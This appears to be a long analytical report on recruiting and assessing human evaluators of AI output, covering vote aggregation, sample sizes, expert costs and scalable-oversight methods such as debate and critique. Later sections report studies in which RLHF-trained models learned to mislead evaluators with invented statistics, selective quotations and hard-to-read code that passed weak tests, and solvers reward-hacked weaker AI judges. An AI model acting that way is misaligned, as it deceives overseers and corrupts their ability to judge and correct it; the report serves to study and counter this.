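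One test used Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled as personal attacks or not. A model trained on majority verdicts was right on 84.9% of new comments, compared with 91.6% using Dawid and Skene's method and 93.5% using REALM. Most developers should expect smaller gains, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built the pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels. Weighting made almost no difference on another dataset, labelled by trained evaluators of similar quality, so developers who have already screened out weak evaluators have less to gain. REALM's reliability estimates were also poor when there were only two possible verdicts. It gave a reliability of 0.28 to one simulated evaluator who was right 90% of the time, although it still ranked evaluators correctly.

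Neither method can detect a mistake that most people make. Both infer reliability from the pattern of verdicts, so a lone evaluator who keeps catching the mistake looks unreliable, and their verdicts count for less. Including items that invite such mistakes and have known answers provides some independent evidence of who is reliable.

Value judgements need to be combined differently, because the aim is to estimate what a population thinks. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, then tried to predict how about half of the workers answered from the answers of the rest. With five-point ratings, a trained model needed about 44% fewer people than simple averaging to predict equally well. With 11-point ratings it needed 54% fewer, and with yes-or-no answers it needed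 almost as many people as averaging.

The saving comes from using information that averaging discards. To estimate how many people would give at most 3 out of 5, averaging counts only how many people in the sample did so. The trained model also uses the difference between a rating of 1 and a rating of 3. But it must be trained on questions that many people have already answered, so it suits a developer who will ask similar questions for a long time.

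### How many judgements a comparison of models needs

The number of evaluators per item matters less when the aim is to find out which of two models people prefer overall. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula:

number of judgements = 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

The win rate is the share of judgements that favour the better model, leaving out ties. The 2.63 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists.

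| True win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 66 |
| 60% | about 263 |
| 56% | about 731 |
| 52% | about 6,575 |

Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The median pair of models differed so much that 26 judgements would have been enough to detect the difference. But 6 of the 34 pairs were close to a tie, and the median pair among those six needed about 500 judgements. A study that finds no difference after 200 judgements may therefore have been too small to detect one.

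Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. A pilot of that size is useful for spotting large differences but unreliable for small ones. After 50 judgements, an observed win rate of 56% is compatible with a true rate of about 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and collect enough judgements to detect it.

The formula assumes independent judgements, which is a reason to spread them over many items. If verdicts on the same item correlate at 0.3, asking 11 people about each item means each judgement provides only a quarter as much information as an independent one. Detecting a 56% win rate would then take about 2,900 judgements on 266 items, instead of one judgement on each of 731 items. Using many evaluators also matters, because one person's taste affects all of their judgements.

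Paying several evaluators to judge each item is worthwhile when their judgments will become the reference answers for scoring models. Simple calculations can underestimate how many evaluators are needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, for one set of toxicity ratings, the best number of evaluators per item rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for each person's habits across items.

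### What expert review costs

Careful evaluation can take a lot of expert time. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of European business decisions, 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on. Two experts then independently graded six models' answers to each question, using a general scoring rubric, a checklist written for that question, and a ranking.

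An expert took about five hours to grade all six answers to one question. Two experts graded each set of answers, so each question took about ten expert hours, and each reading of one answer took about 50 minutes. For 413 questions, that makes about 4,130 hours, which fits the reported total of more than 4,000. The paper gives no hourly rate, though pay was based on early-career salaries. At an assumed €30 an hour, the grading would have cost about €124,000, or €300 per question and €25 per reading. At €100 an hour, it would have cost over €400,000.

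At the same pace, having one expert read both outputs in each of a million pairs would take nearly 1.7 million hours. That is more than the 1.5 million hours a year that US pharmacists could supply at the higher of the two participation rates assumed earlier.

The experts also differed a good deal. Two experts' scores for the same answer correlated at 0.29 on the rubric and 0.52 on the checklist. Higher correlations are better here because they reflect agreement about quality, not shared errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as more people's scores are averaged. Applying it to these published correlations shows that, for the averages of two separate groups to correlate at 0.8, each group would need about ten experts with the rubric but only four with the checklist. Writing a checklist for each question can therefore save much expert time, but everyone who uses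 it may miss what its author overlooked.

Arnal and colleagues also found, by resampling their data, that 150 questions could reliably rank the six models, which would have saved more than 60% of the grading hours. They could know this only after the grading was done, and models closer in quality would need more questions.

### Deciding which items experts should see

A developer can keep expert hours down with a simple rule.

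1. Send an item straight to experts if a correct verdict requires domain expertise.
2. Give every other item to three general evaluators, and send it to an expert if they disagree.
3. Send unanimous verdicts to an expert too if a mistake would be costly enough.

General evaluators may all approve a paracetamol dose because none knows the limit, so their agreement is not evidence that the dose is safe. This is why deciding whether an item needs an expert comes before any vote.

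Some evidence suggests that disagreement is a useful signal on other items. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowdworkers about 8 US cents per label to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert who re-examined 120 comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The comparison relies on one expert's view of a partly subjective question, but it supports having experts review the items evaluators disagree on first.

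For stakes, the developer can compare the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. An expert review is worth paying for if:

chance the verdict is wrong × share of such mistakes an expert would correct × cost of a mistake > cost of the review

In the trap example with three evaluators, an expert review costs €25 and corrects 80% of mistakes. When the evaluators split two to one, the majority is wrong 14% of the time, so a review is worth paying for if a mistake would cost more than about €220. When they all agree, they are wrong 5% of the time, and the threshold rises to about €600. Expert review is therefore worthwhile for drug doses, where a mistake would cost far more than either amount, but not for restaurant tips, where it would cost far less.

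Experts can also do work that affects more than one item. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Forum AI, describes a process in which experts write the standards for judging, label a reference set and settle disagreements. AI judges then grade the large volume of items. When experts kept disagreeing about a standard, the company took its wording to be ambiguous and revised it. An hour spent clarifying a standard improves every later verdict, not just the verdict on one answer.

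### When everyone is confidently wrong

If experts see only the items that evaluators disagree on, they will miss the items that all the evaluators get wrong. In the trap example, three evaluators would give unanimous verdicts on about 730 of 1,000 items, and about 37 of those verdicts would be wrong. They would split on the other 270, where the majority would be wrong about 38 times. Sending every split verdict to an expert who is never wrong would remove only about half of the mistakes.

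Because the evaluators tend to make the same errors, a manager could also mistake their low rate of disagreement for a sign of quality. They would split on 27% of items, and 5% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. If people with the same 86% accuracy made independent errors, they would split on 36% of items, but only 0.4% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

AI judges show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items and right on 290. Independent errors would have made all nine wrong on fewer than one item. If the judges all gave the same wrong answer on each of the 51 items, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

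Escalating by one judge's confidence has a similar weakness. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) let a cheap AI judge called JEV decide the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, this sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. In a wider set of judgements, JEV was fully confident on 2,332 items and wrong on about 50 of them. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so escalating them would have corrected almost nothing. But some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. A person re-examined 26 factual items that both judges had "missed" and found that the evidence did not support the official label on 24 of them.

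To find mistakes that evaluators share, a developer has to send experts a random sample of the items nobody disputed. In the trap example, experts who checked 60 unanimous verdicts would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. At €25 per verdict, this would cost €1,500. Showing that such mistakes are rare takes a larger sample. If experts check 300 unanimous verdicts and find no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among such verdicts is below about 1%.

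Consulting experts works only if they don't share the mistake. In the A/B-test study, the practitioners were the experts, and another 15 like them would probably have confirmed the same wrong predictions. The tests revealed the errors by recording what visitors did.

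## What AI assistance adds to an evaluator's reach

A developer can make judging easier for its current evaluators instead of looking for stronger ones. About 12% of adults reach literacy Level 4 or above, so the pool for a Level 4 task would grow several times larger if an AI assistant let people at Level 3 judge it equally well. Researchers call methods with this aim scalable oversight because they hope the methods will keep working on tasks that people can't judge well alone.

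Help from a model has raised people's accuracy by 16 to 28 percentage points in some experiments, while in others it has made people more confident but no more accurate.

### Critique, debate and decomposition

The summary of the two articles about the bus lane gave the council's figure of four minutes but left out the objection to how the council had measured it. Unaided evaluators often miss omissions like this.

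With critique, a model reads the articles and the summary and lists possible flaws. It might point out that the second article disputes the figure, and quote the sentence. The evaluator finds the sentence, checks whether it supports the criticism, and decides whether the omission matters. Saunders and colleagues (2022) showed how many errors people miss in machine-written summaries, and found that a model's critiques helped people find more of them. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that critics sometimes invent problems, so the evaluator can't simply accept the list.

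AI help works best when it makes answers easy to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that hints improved people's judgement when, for example, they narrowed a long text to one specific hypothesis. People relied too much on the AI for some subjective questions, such as interpreting humour, and some very intricate ones, such as deeply nested logical expressions.

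In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite verdicts, for example that a summary is fair and that it misleads. They answer each other over a few turns, and the evaluator picks the winner. A developer who uses debate for training rewards the winning side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, assuming that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

Decomposition breaks the question into easier ones, such as which article gives the four-minute figure, whether the other article disputes it, and whether the summary mentions the dispute. Different people can answer these, and a simple rule combines their answers by rejecting the summary if the figure is disputed and the summary doesn't mention it. A person or a model still has to think of the right questions.

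The survey's success rates suggest that splitting hard tasks into easier steps could make the pool of potential evaluators roughly five times as large. An adult who scores 300 in numeracy solves 43% of Level 4 items but 93% of Level 2 items. If a Level 4 task could be split into five Level 2 steps, all of which had to be right, this adult would complete about 70% of such tasks (0.93⁵). Reaching 70% without help takes a score of about 360. If scores follow a bell curve, about 26% of adults score above 300 and about 5% score above 360.

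Splitting the task into five Level 3 steps would lower the chance of success. The same adult solves 67% of Level 3 items, so they would get all five steps right only 14% of the time. These figures are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume that mistakes are independent and that the steps cover the whole task. Splitting a task therefore helps only when the steps are much easier than the task itself.

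### Ten people with a chatbot

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early test of whether a model could help people with tasks beyond their ability. They used a design called sandwiching, in which the model's knowledge falls between that of the participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then judge those answers against the experts' answers.

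Five people answered four-option exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school, university and professional subjects. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, a benchmark that tests comprehension of stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, although reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. Everyone answered 100 questions while chatting with one of Anthropic's models, then a different 100 alone.

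| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to trust it on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to see whether it contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked it for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

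The interface revealed the correct answer after every question, which real evaluators cannot count on. This feedback helped people find out which methods worked, though their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half of the work to the second.

The assistant also made people much more confident, raising their average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When the four people's weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to question them.

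### The two people left out

These results cover eight of the ten participants. On each task, one person working alone did far better than the other four, scoring 84% against their average of 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues excluded both people because sandwiching requires participants who lack the skill in question. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

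The exclusions suit the design, but they matter a great deal to a recruiter because, on both tasks, finding the right person helped more than giving the others an assistant. Working alone, each of these two people beat both the average assisted participant and the combined vote of four assisted participants.

Including the two excluded people would raise the unaided averages from 57% to 63% and from 49% to 57%, by simple arithmetic. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them also made it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. A hundred questions are enough to show that a gap of 27 or 40 points isn't luck, but five people are too few to show how common such exceptional people are. If one person in five is exceptional, the share in the group they came from could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

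### One adviser or two

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser in a larger experiment. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each participant chose the statement they believed, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debate group, two copies of the model defended opposite statements in three turns each, of at most 100 words. In the single-adviser group, one copy defended a statement that could be true or false, and the participant could question the model.

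The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58% to 68% | 57% to 73% |

The single adviser and the debate each corrected roughly one in five people, but the single adviser misled more than one in five, while the debate misled fewer than one in twenty. Having an opponent evidently did more to protect people from bad arguments than to help them find good ones. The single adviser also raised confidence more.

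Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the people who changed their answer. If the debate had no effect, changes in each direction should be about equally common, and a split of 19 to 4 would be very unlikely. An exact test on these counts gives a probability of about 0.003. Carro and colleagues used the Holm method to correct for the number of tests they ran, which raised the published figure to 0.028. For the single adviser, the corrected figure is 1.0, so there is no sign of an effect on accuracy.

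The improvement is therefore fairly convincing, but the final accuracy is low. The 57.6% figure comes from 92 people, so its margin of error is about 10 points and it isn't clearly better than chance. People started below 50% because about half of the sample held a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while everyone else's rose from 62% to 70%. The single-adviser group included more people with correct beliefs, so it had less room to improve.

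Combining verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, the majority's accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident people's verdicts raised it to 65%. Letting people discuss a debate with one another did not make them more accurate, but it again made them more confident.

AI judges gained less from the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Three other large models showed no significant change. The larger models could already answer most of the questions, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Earlier experiments fit this explanation, since debate helped most consistently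 when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see.

### Critics and weaker judges in training

Developers could also use debate to decide which answers to reward in training. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak AI judge assess a stronger model's work more accurately. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic responded, with the option to agree. They compared this with letting the proposer argue alone. They used test programs and answer keys to determine which solutions were right.

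The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In those three, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally, and its false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one pairing where debate failed, Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it mostly summarised the others' arguments instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but human evaluators could easily fall into the same habit.

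Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. If this also holds for people, a developer would do better to give the evaluator one good critique and time to check it than a long argument.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set-up at Google DeepMind. Unlike Elasky and colleagues, the team trained a model on the judge's verdicts. The same model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and a weaker model judged the solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key set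 the rewards.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing more. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem, though Kenton and colleagues note that the limits also kept the critic from explaining complicated points clearly.

### Persuasive arguments for the wrong side

Human judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

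People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories used only one speaking order, so two easier stories could explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

Only 30% of people could tell which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest directing evaluators towards physical evidence. This might work, but perhaps the people who cited it were already better judges.

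### Questions on which experts disagree

Decomposing a hard question into smaller ones helps less when some of the smaller ones are also hard to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider how people could check AI-written research on whether the next AI model is safe. One smaller question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new one. Experts could disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole safety assessment.

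Combining the answers is also difficult because research papers, like evaluators, can share errors. If ten papers all find the new model safe but rely on the same mistaken assumption about how such models behave, counting them as independent evidence would make the model look much safer than it is, even if evaluators had judged each paper correctly on its own terms.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of safety research. A 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

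### When the model pulls ahead

Assistance may also help less as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured how often a weaker AI system successfully oversaw a stronger one in four games, including debate. The success rate fell in all four as the stronger system's advantage grew. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people could improve on the model's best result by about 10 points partly because that result was only 66% or 67%. Later models answer such exam questions far more accurately, so an unaided non-expert has little to correct.

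On the other hand, the assistant improves along with the model it criticises. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were also harder to criticise. Kenton and colleagues found that the solver learned to fool a further weakened judge sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. It is unclear which effect will be stronger in the long run, and neither study tested people judging today's strongest models.

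### Putting a limit on false approvals

One reply to the worry about persuasion is to let arguments guide the evaluator's questions but count only completed checks as evidence. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how reliable such a review can be when the person sometimes makes mistakes. The chance that a false claim passes one check is at most:

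1 − c × (1 − q)

Here q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes every check done incorrectly.

One suitable check is the random-column shortcut for the product of two matrices. If each entry in the column is a zero or a one chosen at random, a wrong product passes at most half the time, so q is 0.5. If the evaluator does 90% of the checks correctly, a wrong product has at most a 55% chance of passing each check and at most a 2.8% chance of passing six in a row, however persuasive the model is.

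Careless checking does more harm to correct work. A correct product also has to survive six checks, and if every botched check counts against it, its chance of doing so is only 53%. An evaluator who does 99% of the checks correctly needs just five. A wrong product then gets through at most 3.3% of the time, and a correct one at least 95% of the time. (The error rates in this example are invented.)

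The method needs checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that must satisfy a list of requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the list has 20 requirements and only one is broken, a random check finds it one time in 20. Even a perfect checker would need 59 random checks to cut the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking the whole list would be quicker. For a question such as whether an experiment is relevant, nobody knows how often a false claim would pass, so the formula gives no guarantee.

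No one has measured how reliably people carry out such checks either. Zhang and colleagues used only AI models in their simulations. They expect c to depend on effort, expertise and how demanding the check is, so a suitable skill test might help to predict it. They treat fatigue as a limit on how many checks a person can do.

### What the evaluator still has to do

AI assistance can supply some of what an evaluator would otherwise need to know or find. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the model provided specialist facts for the exam questions and located passages in the stories. A good critique also shows the evaluator where to look, which should help most with omissions.

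The evaluator still has to read and weigh the arguments. A debate in the study by Carro and colleagues could run to 600 words, with two writers interpreting the same subject in incompatible ways. Judging one resembles Desk Cycling, the Level 4 literacy item in which people compare the views of several writers. Debate may therefore give the least help to the weaker readers a developer would hope to recruit. This is a guess, because none of these experiments reports results by reading ability.

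People also need to recognise when AI assistance has failed them, and they tend to overestimate how well they did with it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people, that used reasoning problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first, people using an AI model scored about 3 points higher than a reference group but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

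### Why nobody can state the gain in survey points

A recruiter can't learn from these studies whether an assistant lets someone who scores 300 judge as well as someone who scores 350, because none of them placed its participants on the survey's scale. The gain on the law school problems is in points on a different test, and it measures how well people solve problems rather than how well they judge AI output.

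Gains in accuracy don't convert into survey points at a fixed rate. Success rates rise faster with proficiency on literacy items than on problem-solving items, so a gain of 17 or 18 percentage points can correspond to 25 survey points on Level 4 literacy items and 50 on Level 4 problem-solving items.

Researchers could measure how much AI assistance helps by giving several hundred adults of widely varying ability a test linked to the survey's scale, then asking them to judge items whose correct answers the researchers already know. A randomly chosen half would have an AI assistant. If people needed a score of 350 to reach 80% accuracy without the assistant and 310 with it, the assistant would add the equivalent of 40 points on that task. The assistant should be wrong on some items, because otherwise people could do well just by agreeing with it.

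## Recognising when human judgement no longer carries information

An evaluator's verdict is informative if knowing it changes how likely the output is to be right. Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, and an evaluator approves 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. An approved output then has a 90% chance of being right, up from 50%. If the evaluator approved 70% of both, an approved output would still have a 50% chance of being right, so the developer would learn nothing from the verdict.

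A developer can therefore look for an approval gap:

approval gap = share of right outputs approved − share of wrong outputs approved

The second term is the false approval rate. The evaluator described earlier who approved everything was 96% accurate but had a gap of zero. A negative gap is worse than a gap of zero, because approved outputs are then less likely to be right than rejected ones. A developer who knew the gap was negative could reverse the verdicts, but would need to test the evaluator on items with known answers to find out.

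### How fast the information runs out

Information theory measures the value of a verdict in bits. One bit is what a perfect answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides. If right and wrong outputs are equally common and the evaluator is equally accurate on both, then:

information per verdict = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the accuracy of the judgements. A judgement carries 0.53 bits of information at 90% accuracy, 0.03 at 60% and zero at 50%. Accuracy falls by a third between 90% and 60%, but the information falls by about 95%.

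Less accurate evaluators must make more judgements to detect the same difference between two models. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and model B 50%. If evaluators judge correctly with probability p, the share of outputs they approve is (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × the share that are right, so the real difference of 10 points is multiplied by 2p − 1. Evaluators who are 90% accurate approve A's outputs 8 points more often than B's, compared with only 2 points for evaluators who are 60% accurate. Random variation stays about the same size, so the number of judgements needed grows in proportion to 1 / (2p − 1)².

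| Judging accuracy | Bits per verdict | Judgements needed, relative to a perfect evaluator | Judgements of each model needed to tell A from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | about 500 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.6 | about 800 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 4 | about 2,100 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 25 | about 13,000 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 100 | about 52,500 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The last column is calculated for a 90% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. At a dollar per judgement, the comparison would cost about $1,600 with evaluators who are 90% accurate and $105,000 with evaluators who are 55% accurate. When evaluators are better at judging one kind of output than the other, the approval gap replaces 2p − 1, and the rule still roughly holds.

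### Noise and systematic error

These costs assume that evaluators' mistakes are random, meaning that another evaluator, or the same one on another day, would not repeat them. With enough labels, random mistakes average out, but systematic ones, which evaluators keep making on the same kind of output, do not. An average accuracy of 60% could mean that evaluators have a 60% chance of being right on each item, or that they are always right on 60% of items and always wrong on the rest. A developer can distinguish these cases by giving many evaluators the same items with known answers and checking whether the mistakes are concentrated on particular items.

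Training can make a systematic error much more common, because it rewards whatever evaluators approve. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 45% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but convincing. Evaluators approve 80% of the right answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 90% of the convincing ones. In the standard theory of RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model, training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(k × approval rate), then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%. A weaker penalty means a larger k.

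| k | Right | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Approved by evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 45% | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 78% | 0.2% | 21% | 82% |
| 20 | 58% | under 0.1% | 42% | 84% |
| 40 | 15% | under 0.1% | 85% | 88% |

In this invented example, training first improves the answers by removing the plainly wrong ones. After that, it can raise approval only by replacing right answers with convincing wrong ones. A developer who tracked only approval would see an improvement in every row. Hiring more evaluators would not help, because the approval rates are already averages over an arbitrarily large number of people.

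### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of whether ordinary training teaches models to mislead human evaluators. The researchers used two tasks they could mark without human opinion. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

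The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. They had too few human verdicts for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a couple of simple tests, and passing the two tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did.

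Next, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
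| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and by 18.3 points in programming. Evaluators' overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers measured false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

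Readers in the first experiment got 58.5% of their verdicts wrong, which is worse than chance. In programming, evaluators' accuracy fell from 68.7% before training to 54.3% after. If they were equally accurate on right and wrong programs, a developer would need about 19 times as many labels after training to learn the same amount, and even that estimate holds only if the errors are random.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators resorted to running tests, which the faulty programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's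 tests but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often. This suggests that the earlier reward, rather than training in general, had caused the model to mislead people.

The models were small and dated from 2023, and the time limits were tight, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people approve the errors of current systems. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the evaluators' skill. Stronger readers might have approved fewer errors, and recruiters would most like to know whether that is true. In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with an AI model as the judge. The solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell, and adding a critic delayed this. The result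 supports the mechanism but doesn't measure the effect on people.

### Checking whether verdicts are still informative

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that rising approval is a warning sign when an independent measure of correctness stays flat. Developers can take that measure from known-answer items, planted errors or later outcomes.

A developer can measure the approval gap directly with known-answer items. To show that a team is better than chance, the developer needs about 30 items if the team's accuracy is 75%, about 210 if it is 60% and about 850 if it is 55%. These figures come from the earlier formula for telling two evaluators apart, with the weaker one set at 50%. The items should all be different and include the current model's mistakes, since training may have removed the kinds of error that evaluators learned to look for last year.

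Planted errors test people during real work. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used them in *EduPanel* to see whether experts notice when an AI judge is wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, from factual accuracy to pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but did not say they had changed some of its scores by two or more points on a five-point scale. The researchers also left out any planted error that nobody could verify from the video.

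The experts clearly disagreed with the AI on 44% of the 26 planted errors, and on 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of errors of two points, 41% of errors of three points and 55% of errors of four. Even when the AI's score was wrong by the whole length of the scale, then, they missed it nearly half the time. ("Missed" includes neutral responses, so some of the experts may have had doubts.)

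These verdicts still carry information. The 34-point approval gap provides about 0.11 bits per verdict if right and wrong scores are equally common. But a developer learns much more from an objection than from silence. If 4% of an AI judge's scores were wrong, an expert's objection would raise the chance of an error to about 15%, and no objection would lower it only to 2.5%. If three experts judged independently, flagging every score that any of them objected to would catch 82% of errors but also flag 27% of correct scores.

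The experts also seldom acted on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error, compared with 17% where it was about right. A developer who recorded only final scores would have lost most of the signal, so disagreement is worth recording separately.

Later outcomes are the strongest evidence, but they take time to arrive and usually cover only the outputs that somebody approved. If 3% of approved code changes cause a fault within three months, the developer can't tell whether the reviews help without knowing how many of the rejected changes would have failed. To estimate this, the developer could run a random sample of the rejected changes in a test environment. If they fail no more often than the approved ones, the reviews carry no information about which changes will fail.

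### Agreement rises for good and bad reasons

Measuring agreement between evaluators takes less work than testing their accuracy, and it needs no answer key. But it can't replace accuracy tests, because evaluators with correlated errors also agree on wrong verdicts.

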